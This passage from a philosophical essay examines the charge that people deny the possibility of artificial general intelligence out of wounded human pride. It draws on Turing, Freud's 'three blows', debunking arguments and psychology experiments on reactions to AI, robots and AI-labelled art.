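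The other three were the crudeness of all machinery before about 1940, Gödel's theorem, and the idea that a machine's intelligence only reflects its maker's. Turing answered these with arguments and didn't suggest that people who cited Gödel were merely protecting their pride.

By 1950 the first reason had become the "heads in the sand" objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this objection expresses fears about what would follow if machines could think, and is not an argument that they can't. Turing wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it "affects most of us who think about it at all". He said that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that it is best if we are *necessarily* superior, because then we are in no danger of losing our commanding position. He thought this feeling also explained the popularity of the theological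 objection. Here he does make the charge, since he claims that a wish produces a belief, but he gave no evidence for it. He thought that people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls.

In a BBC talk in 1951, Turing made only the milder claim. If machines came to think better than we do, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He added that pigs or rats could in theory humble us in the same way, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. In another talk from about the same time, he predicted that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, a motive of self-interest, not pride. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

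Turing's 1948 report also contains an explanation of disbelief that does not involve pride. He called intelligence an "emotional" concept, meaning that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind. Once we can explain and predict how a thing behaves, we are less tempted to credit it with intelligence. This would account for the AI effect at least as well as pride does. It also covers cases where no machine is involved and human superiority is not in question. For example, someone who multiplies large numbers in their head seems less brilliant after they explain the shortcut.

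### Freud's three blows

The idea that science keeps wounding human pride is usually associated with Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In lectures he gave between 1915 and 1917, he said that humanity's "naive self-love" had suffered two great blows. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans descend from animals. Freud said psychology was now delivering a third, more bitter blow by showing that the conscious self is not master in its own house.

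In a 1917 essay, *A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud used the three blows to explain why people rejected his theory. He said the difficulty was emotional, not intellectual. So he was making the charge of wounded pride in defence of his own work.

The science writer John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*, reports the historian Gabriel Finkelstein's claim that Freud took the idea from the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond. Du Bois-Reymond called Darwin "the Copernicus of the organic world" in a eulogy after Darwin's death in 1882. Freud had read du Bois-Reymond's essays, and his own teacher in Vienna was du Bois-Reymond's best friend. But the passage Horgan quotes doesn't mention humiliation. Du Bois-Reymond wrote that man had now taken "his proper place at the head of his brethren", which sounds more like a compliment, so Freud seems to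 have added the wounded self-love himself.

Du Bois-Reymond also believed that science would never explain consciousness, yet he welcomed Copernicus's and Darwin's discoveries. So a person can think that something about the mind will stay out of reach without resenting either discovery.

Freud's use of the charge is a warning to anyone who wants to use it about AI, because someone who attributes every objection to wounded pride never has to answer any of them. Many people surely did find psychoanalysis insulting, but others rejected it because they thought the evidence was poor. The philosopher Karl Popper, for example, objected that its followers could explain any human behaviour, so nothing could count against it.

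### AI as the fourth blow

Several recent writers have added AI to Freud's list, but not all of them accuse sceptics of wounded pride. Santaella and Kaufman (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence as humans’ fourth narcissistic wound*, use the wound to explain the uproar over ChatGPT. They say that image generators mainly affected artists and designers, whereas ChatGPT affects an ability everyone has, the use of language. They are themselves sceptical about machine understanding and call such programs "nothing more than simulations", but they think a convincing imitation is enough to wound us.

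Chen and colleagues close their *Nature* article, as quoted by Daily Nous, with a similar list that puts Turing in Freud's place. They write that the arrival of intelligent machines "invites us to rethink our standing". That remark is about what accepting AGI would mean for us, not why some people refuse to accept it. They do accuse critics of anthropocentric bias, but a person can judge machines by an unfair standard without pride.

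Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026) make the charge in *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution*. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, is a co-author. The paper describes two defensive reactions to AI. One is denial, in which people treat AI as a mere tool and insist that "real" understanding remains untouched. The other is "catastrophic projection", in which people imagine AI as a rival and project their own fears of dependence onto it. The paper says both reactions protect a flattering image of humans as the unchallenged centre.

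This diagnosis fits two opposite beliefs equally well, that machines will never understand anything and that they may take over the world. If wounded self-love can produce either belief, then holding one of them is not evidence of wounded self-love. Hinton, a co-author, is one of the best-known people warning that AI may escape human control, so the diagnosis might apply to him too. Cambria and colleagues support the diagnosis with psychoanalytic theory and historical parallels, not with measurements of why people believe what they do.

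Other writers list pride alongside better reasons for doubt. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig give four reasons why people are reluctant to say AGI has arrived: healthy scepticism about how to measure it, commitment to rival theories, devotion to human or biological exceptionalism, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the third has much to do with pride, and the first is a good reason for doubt.

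VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* uses the word "denial" for the public's belief that AI is faltering and produces "slop". The word suggests that people are refusing to accept an established fact. The article cites surveys in which 20% of organisations said they get tangible value from generative AI and 85% said they increased their AI investment in 2025. These figures are evidence about whether current AI is useful, but they don't show that someone who doubts AGI is in denial.

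### Whether history supports the charge

Cambria and colleagues argue from the precedent of Copernicus and Darwin, whose ideas people first met with denial and ridicule and then gradually accepted. Their examples of this resistance are Galileo's trial in 1633 and the Oxford debate of 1860, in which Bishop Samuel Wilberforce mocked the implications of Darwin's theory for human dignity.

But some of the resistance rested on scientific evidence rather than dignity. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over a year. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, looked for this shift and found none. The stars are so far away that astronomers didn't measure the shift until 1838. Galileo's observations of Venus refuted the ancient system of Ptolemy, but they were compatible with Tycho's own system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun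 circles the Earth. Darwin faced a similar problem when the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated, from the rate at which the Earth loses heat, that it was only about 100 million years old, which seemed too little time for natural selection. Tycho and Kelvin were both wrong, but other scientists could show this only by finding the mistakes in their assumptions.

Moving the Earth out of the centre may not have been an insult. In medieval cosmology the heavens were the perfect region and the Earth lay at the bottom. Galileo seems to have seen the move as a promotion, since he wrote that the Earth was not the place where the refuse of the universe collects. Medieval Christians also believed that angels were more intelligent than humans.

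Freud's list is also selective, because it includes only discoveries that turned out to be right. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was watching for tiny movements that people made without realising it when he reached the right number. Someone could have accused Pfungst of defending human superiority, and perhaps he did enjoy the result, but Hans couldn't do arithmetic whatever Pfungst's motives were.

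### Fear and human exceptionalism

Fear of what intelligent machines might do is a different motive from pride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the "heads in the sand" objection lists the loss of our superiority alongside worries that machines might supplant, enslave or exterminate us. Someone with a low opinion of humanity could still fear extermination. Fear is also an odd explanation for disbelief in AGI, because it gives people a reason to stop engineers from building it, which makes sense only if the engineers might succeed. Fear might still lead someone to hope that AGI is impossible and then to believe it, but that would be wishful thinking about danger rather than wounded pride.

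Human exceptionalism is the thesis that humans have a capacity nothing else shares. People can hold it without taking satisfaction in it, and it doesn't imply that machines could never have the capacity. Penn and colleagues, for example, think that only humans can reason about relations between relations, but they don't think such reasoning is beyond computers.

### Anthropocentric bias

A judge can also be unfair to machines through carelessness. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes two common mistakes. One is overlooking an incidental obstacle that stops a system from showing an ability it has. The other is dismissing a system's way of solving a problem merely because humans solve it differently.

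The first mistake is to confuse performance with competence. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A pupil who knows the history of Rome may fail a history exam written in a language he can't read. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites similar problems in tests of language models, including Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's finding that the incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

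Andrew Lampinen found a clear case of an unequal comparison in 2024. Earlier researchers had compared people with language models on grammar in nested sentences, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". The models seemed to do worse, but only the people had received training before the test. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, it did better than the people had.

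In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for a related problem in research on animals, the habit of comparing them with an exaggerated picture of human performance. He later applied the idea to AI. The claim that children learn from far fewer examples than machines may partly reflect this habit. A child who watches one dog for a minute sees it from hundreds of slightly different angles, so counting that as a single example makes the child look more efficient than she is. The comparison needs more care than people usually give it, though language models still read far more words than any child hears.

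*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports Buckner's warning but adds that a human viewpoint can also make us too generous to machines. Its example is the imaginary vehicles of neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. In a simple version, a vehicle has two light sensors, each wired to a wheel. If each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side, the vehicle swerves away from a lamp as if afraid. If the wires cross, it charges at the lamp as if angry. An observer who doesn't know about the wiring may think the vehicle has emotions.

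Critics and enthusiasts can therefore both be anthropocentric. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports that people who think AI reasons poorly tend to overrate the logic of texts written by humans and rely more on differences in style than on objective criteria. It finds the same preoccupation with humans in people who think AI systems may be conscious. Wounded pride need not be the cause, since people know human reasoning best and may use it as their measure for that reason.

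Some accusations of bias are unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have called Turing's game chauvinistic, because only something that can hold a conversation with us can pass it. But Turing never claimed that anything that fails must lack intelligence.

Feser objects that Chen and colleagues rule out human requirements without saying which requirements should remain. They say that an intelligent system need not be built like a human mind, and Feser answers that someone could say the same to defend the idea of an intelligent stone. Feser is right to ask for a criterion, but AGI is already defined by its ability to do the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and a stone can't do any of them.

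### Maudlin on how a thing was made

In his comment at Daily Nous, Maudlin answered the charge of bias by arguing that how a thing was made is evidence. In his view, we first understand intelligence from our own case, then attribute it to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something suitably similar, not just producing the same answers. We rely on background knowledge even with people. If a student gives excellent answers in an exam, we usually conclude that she understands the subject, but we withdraw that conclusion if we find out she was reading them from a phone.

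He denies that this favours humans, or even life on Earth. He would more readily call a silicon-based alien intelligent than a computer that behaved the same way, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, while a large team of engineers built the computer. So pride in being human would be a poor explanation of his view.

Maudlin is right that a thing's origin can be evidence, but how much it should count depends on what else we know. The phone matters because it explains the student's answers without any understanding on her part. Knowing that engineers built a computer doesn't explain its answers in that way, because they could have built one that works them out. When researchers can look inside a model, as they did with the one that learned Othello, its origin matters less.

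Another commenter asked whether any performance could convince Maudlin by itself, even if the machine worked very differently from us. He said no, because a lookup table could produce the same output. That answer makes sense for intelligence as he understands it. But AGI is a matter of which tasks a machine can do, and a machine's origin doesn't change which tasks it has done. Its origin can still be a reason to doubt that it will do as well on tasks nobody has tried yet.

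### The debunking argument

Suppose that pride really does make some people think AGI impossible. To turn this into a criticism of their belief, one needs what philosophers call a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. It might run as follows:

1. Critics believe that AGI is impossible because the idea of it threatens their sense of human superiority.
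2. They would feel this threat, and so hold the belief, whether or not AGI is possible.
3. A belief that people would hold whether or not it was true is unjustified, unless they also have good independent reasons for it.
4. These critics have no good independent reasons.

It follows that their belief is unjustified, but not that AGI is possible. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you learned that your belief came only from the pill, you should stop relying on it until you had checked a history book, even though Napoleon did lose.

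It is a genetic fallacy to infer that a claim is true or false from the way people came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is no reason to believe anything about benzene, but chemists accepted the ring structure because it explained the chemical evidence.

Premise 1 needs evidence about particular people, and it is doubtful for some of them. Feferman, for example, shared Penrose's doubts about a computational model of the mind but still criticised his argument. Cambria and colleagues themselves say that human dignity need not depend on being the cleverest. Someone who agreed with them could find Penrose's argument convincing without any wounded pride.

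Premise 2 can fail too, because pride is sometimes based on facts. A chess grandmaster's belief that she will beat her neighbour is flattering, but she is proud of her chess because she keeps winning. People may likewise be proud of human thought because it surpasses anything else they have met. Their pride would then be based on evidence, although evidence about animals and past machines is a fairly weak guide to what engineers could build in future.

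The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Nobody can know that the critics lack good reasons without examining the reasons they give. If those reasons are bad, the belief is unjustified whatever caused it, and if they are good, the charge of pride fails.

Motives matter more when we have to rely on somebody's judgement. Suppose we think AGI is equally likely to be possible or impossible, and we ask an expert who would say "impossible" 90% of the time if AGI were impossible and 30% of the time if it were possible. If she says "impossible", the odds that AGI is impossible become 90 to 30, or 75%. A proud expert might say "impossible" 90% of the time if AGI were impossible and 80% of the time if it were possible. His verdict raises the probability to only about 53%, because he would probably have said the same thing either way.

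Pride can make an intuition weaker evidence. Searle finds it obvious that a system of water pipes could not understand Chinese. If pride would lead people to find this obvious even if such a system did understand, their confidence is poor evidence. Pride can also be a reason to distrust a standard that changes whenever a machine meets it. A critic can answer that suspicion by saying in advance which results would change their mind.

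A stated proof doesn't require this kind of trust, because other people can check the steps. Guerzhoy's objection to van Rooij and colleagues, and Chalmers's to Penrose, are equally good whether or not pride motivated the people they criticise. A motive can still be a reason to check a proof carefully, since mistakes go unnoticed for longer when the author and the readers like the conclusion.

An anonymous commenter at Daily Nous made a similar complaint about Chen and colleagues, saying that a compelling argument would stand on its own without implications about opponents. The commenter is right about motives, but a biased standard can be relevant to the debate itself. For example, critics might require AI to have a body but not require one of an alien heard over the radio. A reader can check whether they do this, and whether they have a good reason, without knowing how they feel.

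### Where each argument draws the line

Most arguments that artificial general intelligence is impossible don't separate humans from everything else, though we would expect them to if pride in being human were behind them.

| Argument | Obstacle for computers | What shares our side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Theological objection | They have no immortal soul. | No other animal |
| Feser and Ross | They can't grasp concepts or exact meanings. | No other animal |
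| Lucas | They can't see that their own Gödel sentence is true. | Perhaps an artificial mind that is no longer a machine in his sense |
| Dreyfus and Denning | They lack know-how that comes from a body and a culture. | Creatures with similar bodies and upbringing |
| Penrose | They can only compute, and understanding requires more. | Anything that uses the same physical processes as the brain |
| Searle | Running a program doesn't give them the brain's causal powers. | Other animals with such brains, and any artificial machine with the same powers |
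| Jaeger and Roli | They don't maintain themselves. | Every living thing, including bacteria |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Nobody can adequately model a complex system. | All complex systems, including the weather |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Nobody can find the right program from examples in a feasible time. | No line in principle, since human thought is also computation |

Pride explains the first two lines better than the others. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his tradition no other animal can do this, so the line separates humans from all other animals, as a proud human would want. But pride doesn't explain this perfectly, because the same tradition places humans below the angels.

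*Our Coming AI Dominion* (2026) summarises lectures by Michael Augros of Thomas Aquinas College, who argues that the parts of a machine can only act on one another from outside. A cognitive act, he says, takes place within a single unified thing, and only organisms are unified in that way. Augros and Feser both draw on Aquinas, but on Augros's argument a machine is incapable of cognition because it is an artefact, not because it isn't human.

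Jaeger's view is even harder to explain by human pride, since he credits a bacterium with something that the best computer lacks. Landgrebe and Smith's limit would apply to a turbulent stream even in a world without people. Van Rooij and colleagues place the limit on what human engineers can do, which is unflattering to the engineers.

The table is better evidence about the arguments than about the people who use them. Someone who wants machines to rank below humans could use Jaeger's argument without caring that it also sets bacteria apart from machines. People may also take pride in being alive, or in having brains. And an argument that singles out humans may be right to do so, since humans do differ from all other animals in some ways. It isn't vain, for example, to point out that no other species writes books.

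Searle, Jaeger and Lucas all allow that something artificial could equal human beings. Someone determined to protect human superiority would have no reason to allow this.

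## Evidence about motives on both sides

The charge that wounded pride leads people to think artificial general intelligence is impossible is a causal claim, so psychologists can test it. They have run many experiments on how people react when machines seem too much like them, but few of these experiments measure that effect.

### What an experiment would have to show

To support the charge, an experiment would have to show that people lower their estimates of what machines can do when they feel that humans are becoming less special. A researcher might show two groups the same recordings of a machine at work, make only one group feel threatened, and then ask both what machines can do now and what they could ever do. If the threatened group gave lower estimates, the recordings couldn't explain the difference, because both groups had seen the same ones.

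It is hard to threaten people's pride without also informing them about machines. Telling one group that machines now write good novels may hurt their pride, but it also gives them a reason to think machines are capable. A better method might be to change how much people feel they have at stake without telling them anything new about machines. For example, one group could first write about why human worth doesn't depend on being the cleverest. If pride lowers people's estimates of what machines could do, that group should give higher estimates than the other.

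The researcher also has to ask whether people think a machine could do something, not how much they would value the result. A collector will pay far less for a perfect forgery of a Vermeer than for a real Vermeer, without doubting the forger's skill. Someone can likewise care less about a machine's painting without denying that a machine could paint it.

### Changing what counts as human

Santoro and Monin (2023), in *The AI Effect*, tested whether news about AI changes people's idea of what makes us human. They call this change the "AI effect", a term previously used for an effect concerning tasks that machines have mastered. They listed ten attributes that AI seemed to share with humans, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love.

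*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the project's main experiment, in which about 800 people read either an article titled "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings. The project consisted of five studies with 5,111 people, and in one of them a brief mention of advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

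Santoro and Monin had also expected people to play down the attributes that humans share with AI, but participants didn't. Once machines became good at logic, we would expect people who protected their pride by moving the standard to say that logic had never been very important. Readers of the AI article rated logic as essential to human nature as the other readers did. These ratings don't show what the readers thought machines could do.

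A preliminary survey of 200 people comes closer to supporting the charge, although it was only meant to sort the attributes. The respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty attributes, including "doing computations", which computers had done better than people for decades. They seem to have underestimated machines. But they had not been made to feel threatened, and some may have had a broader idea of computation in mind, so we can't conclude that pride was the cause.

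In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They ask whether people who now use these models every day still feel threatened.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), a later set of three experiments with 920 people, found the effect that Santoro and Monin had looked for without success. When robots seemed to have more agency, roughly the ability to think, plan and act for oneself, people rated agency as less important to being human. The results may differ because this project was about robots and theirs was about AI in general. People who rate agency as less important to being human can still think that robots have plenty of it.

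In a preliminary study for *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found that AlphaGo's victory over a human Go champion threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. In three experiments, people who had been thinking about comparisons between humans and machines were more likely than a control group to say that other qualities, such as emotional responsiveness, were uniquely human or that humans surpass machines in them.

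This study bears more directly on the charge of pride than Santoro and Monin's, because the judgement that humans surpass machines is at least partly about machines. Winning at Go is also no evidence that a machine responds badly to emotions, so the participants weren't simply drawing a conclusion from new evidence. But they may have rated humans higher without rating machines lower. Or the comparison may have reminded them of cold calculation, which would make machines seem unemotional even if nobody's pride was hurt.

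According to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, researchers proposed that people group an AI with humans when it seems to have emotions. Because people still think an AI has less of a mind than a person, this grouping can lower their view of humans. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically defend human superiority.

### Humanlike robots

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, found that people attributed the most mind to the robots that threatened them most. We might expect the opposite if threatened people deny that machines have minds. Each of the 182 participants saw pictures of one robot, which was either a mechanical robot, such as a wheeled vehicle, a humanoid robot with a head and limbs, or an android built to look exactly like a person. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

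| Type of robot | Damage to humans and their identity | Ability to feel | Ability to plan and control itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 2.19 | 1.35 | 2.50 |
| Humanoid | 2.62 | 1.80 | 2.89 |
| Android | 3.23 | 2.39 | 3.17 |

The difference in perceived damage between androids and mechanical robots is fairly large, at about 0.74 times the typical spread of individual answers (a measure called Cohen's d). But all the averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so most people were neither very worried nor very impressed.

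In a second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, said that androids blurred the line between humans and machines the most. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that this blurring explained why androids seemed more damaging. But their measure of damage included statements that the robot could be used for evil or would soon control humans. Someone could agree with these out of ordinary fear, without feeling that humans had become less special.

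In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with small groups of students and got similar results. Among the 55 students in their first study, average perceived damage rose from 2.02 for mechanical robots to 4.12 for androids. Participants who attributed more mind to a robot also tended to see it as more dangerous.

In these studies, threat and the perception of mind went together. Threat might still lead people to deny androids some of the mind they would attribute to them if they felt safe. To test this, researchers would have to vary the threat while showing everyone the same robot.

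### Art with an AI label

Experiments with art hold the evidence constant better, because researchers can show everyone the same picture and change only the label. In *Defending humankind* (Millet and colleagues, 2023), people liked a work less, found it less creative and felt less awe when they thought an AI had made it. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative, and Millet and colleagues concluded that devaluing AI art protects a shaken belief in human uniqueness.

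This is what we would expect if people were defending human uniqueness, but it has a simpler explanation. Someone who sincerely believes that machines can't be creative will rate a painting as less creative on learning that a machine made it, whether that belief came from pride, an argument or experience with bad computer art.

*Will people embrace AI art?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanations. An AI had generated all the paintings used, including those with a human name on the label. In the first study, 60 Chinese students rated the paintings labelled as human work as more creative (d = 0.63) and more beautiful (d = 0.92). A separate group saw the paintings without labels and rated the two sets about equally, so the labels caused the difference.

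Part of the effect seems to come from respect for effort. In another study, students read about an imaginary program called SuperPainter, which spent 30 to 40 minutes on each painting. They rated its paintings as more creative than those of an ordinary AI, but less creative than those of human artists. Pride doesn't obviously explain why a slow machine seems more creative than a fast one.

The next study comes closest to the experiment needed to test the charge. In it, 120 students compared pairs of paintings, one labelled as the work of a company's employees and the other as the work of an AI. Half had read that the company might use the AI to replace some of its artists, and the other half had read that it might buy the AI to help them. Those who had read about replacement were much less likely to choose the AI's painting as the more creative one (d = 1.04) and liked the AI's paintings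 less (d = 1.26).

The evidence was the same for both groups, and creativity is a kind of ability, so this result gives the charge some support. But the threat was to the artists' jobs, not to human uniqueness. The students also believed they were testing the AI for the company, so they could protect jobs by choosing the employees' paintings. The other students had a reason to favor the AI's paintings, because they had read that the AI would reduce the artists' workload if it proved effective. The threat alone may therefore not explain the gap between the groups.

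The label made no clear difference when Zhang and colleagues tested scientific ideas instead of art. They asked 102 students to rate possible uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin. Students who thought an AI had suggested a use rated it about as novel and useful as those who thought a person had. If people were defending human superiority in general, we would expect them to do so here too, since people take at least as much pride in scientific ideas as in paintings.

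People may want something from art that they don't want from a list of uses for resin. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes five experiments with over 1,500 people, the first with visitors to two art museums. The visitors looked at pictures of human suffering, including miners and survivors of natural disasters. The researchers expected people to feel less awe, and therefore less empathy, if they thought no human mind was behind the picture. Someone who reacts this way may think the machine paints perfectly well but that they can't learn anything about suffering from it.

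### Denying that machines are competent

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a poster presented at a psychology conference in May 2026, provides the most direct support for the charge. Wang reports ten studies of people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum, with one side's gain being the other's loss. These people felt that AI threatened human identity and responded partly with "competence denial". The effect was stronger when the AI was superior to humans and weaker when the task was dangerous.

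That is close to the charge, and the finding about dangerous tasks fits it well, since few people would feel humbled by a machine that clears mines. But the abstract doesn't give sample sizes, effect sizes or the wording of the questions, so we can't judge how large the effect is or how Wang separated denial from honest doubt. The studies also concern resistance to using AI, and someone might deny that today's AI is competent at a job but still expect later systems to do it well.

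### Seeing minds in machines

Critics of AGI can make an equally personal accusation, that believers are fooled by machines that only seem to have minds. This tendency dates back at least to 1948, when Turing wrote that playing chess against a "paper machine", a person following a program by hand, gave him a definite feeling of competing with something alive.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA at MIT, was disturbed by how people reacted to it. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign of how easily a simple program could delude normal people. It is only an anecdote, though, and the secretary may just have wanted privacy, as people do with their diaries, without thinking that the program understood her.

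Surveys provide better evidence. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, and about two thirds thought it might have some degree of conscious experience. People who used it more often gave it higher ratings for consciousness. A critic could say that its fluent conversation had fooled regular users, while a believer could say that they knew it better, and the survey doesn't show which is right.

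Researchers have also looked at whether fear affects these judgements. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) found that people who saw more consciousness and human likeness in companion chatbots tended to have a better opinion of them. The study had started from the reasonable assumption that these people would find the chatbots more disturbing, perhaps because such chatbots threaten human uniqueness. The finding is also the opposite of the pattern with androids, so a humanlike mind doesn't always seem threatening.

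To show that a wish causes the belief, researchers would again have to keep the machine the same and vary the motive. Nicholas Epley and colleagues came close in 2008, when they reported that lonelier people were more likely to see humanlike qualities in gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away when it rings. The gadgets were the same for everyone, so something about the people explains the difference. But this was a correlation in a small sample, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether the clock could do everything a person can.

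Believing that something is conscious is different from believing that it is intelligent. Many people attribute feelings to their dogs without expecting them to match human intelligence, and Belrose denies that AI could ever be conscious but puts no limit on its intelligence. Evidence that people see minds too readily therefore does little to show that belief in AGI is a mistake.

### Money

Companies that sell AI have a reason to encourage belief in AGI, since investors will pay more for shares in a company whose machines might do almost any job. But a company can also have a reason to deny that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft long excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI, and Microsoft a reason to disagree. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent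 panel of experts would have to confirm any such announcement.

An incentive doesn't prove that anyone's judgement has changed. Medicine has good evidence that money can affect published conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer had funded the study. Similar evidence about AGI might come from comparing forecasts by equally knowledgeable researchers with and without shares in AI companies. Even then, it would be hard to separate cause from effect, because people who already expect AGI are more likely to join a company trying to build it.

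Financial motives are also easy to invent after the fact. In May 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that AI might cause human extinction. A cynic could call this advertising for a powerful product, but could also have accused them of protecting sales if they had said AI was harmless. Landgrebe founded an AI company and argues that AGI is impossible. He could be arguing against his own interests, or he could want customers to buy today's AI instead of waiting for something better.

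### Religion and conspiracy theories

People on both sides have compared their opponents to religious believers. In his 2023 essay for The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who described talk about the dangers of AI as "a particular kind of religious discourse in a secular age". Hoel makes the same charge against those who dismiss the danger. He suspects they believe, deep down, that humans are above biology and that our place as the dominant species is "magically assured". A commenter on the essay replied that there was more magical thinking and panic among those who fear AI.

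None of them offers evidence about why people hold their views, and Hoel himself says he hasn't noticed that actual religious belief makes a difference in these discussions. Some hopes for AGI, such as an end to disease or death, resemble religious ones, but that resemblance doesn't show whether a machine will be able to do what people hope or fear. Vaccines work, even though they too fulfilled an old hope of deliverance from disease.

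In 2025 the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in *MIT Technology Review*. The comparison has some force when believers give no date, or move the date each time it passes, because no result could prove them wrong. It has much less force against a forecaster who names a date and a test in advance and changes her estimate when the results come in. Critics of AGI can protect their view in the same way, by deciding after each success that the task never required intelligence.

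### What this means for a particular argument

Critics are sometimes accused of pride because their view would be comforting, but people can make a comforting claim for reasons other than comfort. In Worldcrunch, a theologian treats AI as a new addition to Freud's list of insults to human pride and discusses possible remedies, including pointing out that a language model is only a "stochastic parrot".

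Most participants in the experiments with known samples were students or members of the public, not philosophers or scientists who had published an argument that AGI is impossible. The results are also averages, so they can't show that threat caused a particular person's low opinion of AI. Even if the large effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiment came entirely from threat, about 15% of the threatened students would still have judged the AI's paintings more favourably than the average student in the other group did, assuming the usual bell-shaped spread.

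The experiments do give us a reason to check arguments that depend on someone's opinion of a machine's work. Since labels affect how people judge art, a critic who says that machines write only shallow essays might judge them differently without knowing which ones came from a machine. So might an admirer who finds a chatbot's advice unusually wise. We can test both by mixing the machine's work with human work and hiding the labels. This test doesn't apply to Searle's argument or to the proofs from Lucas, Penrose, and van Rooij and colleagues, since none of them depends on a low opinion of a machine's work.
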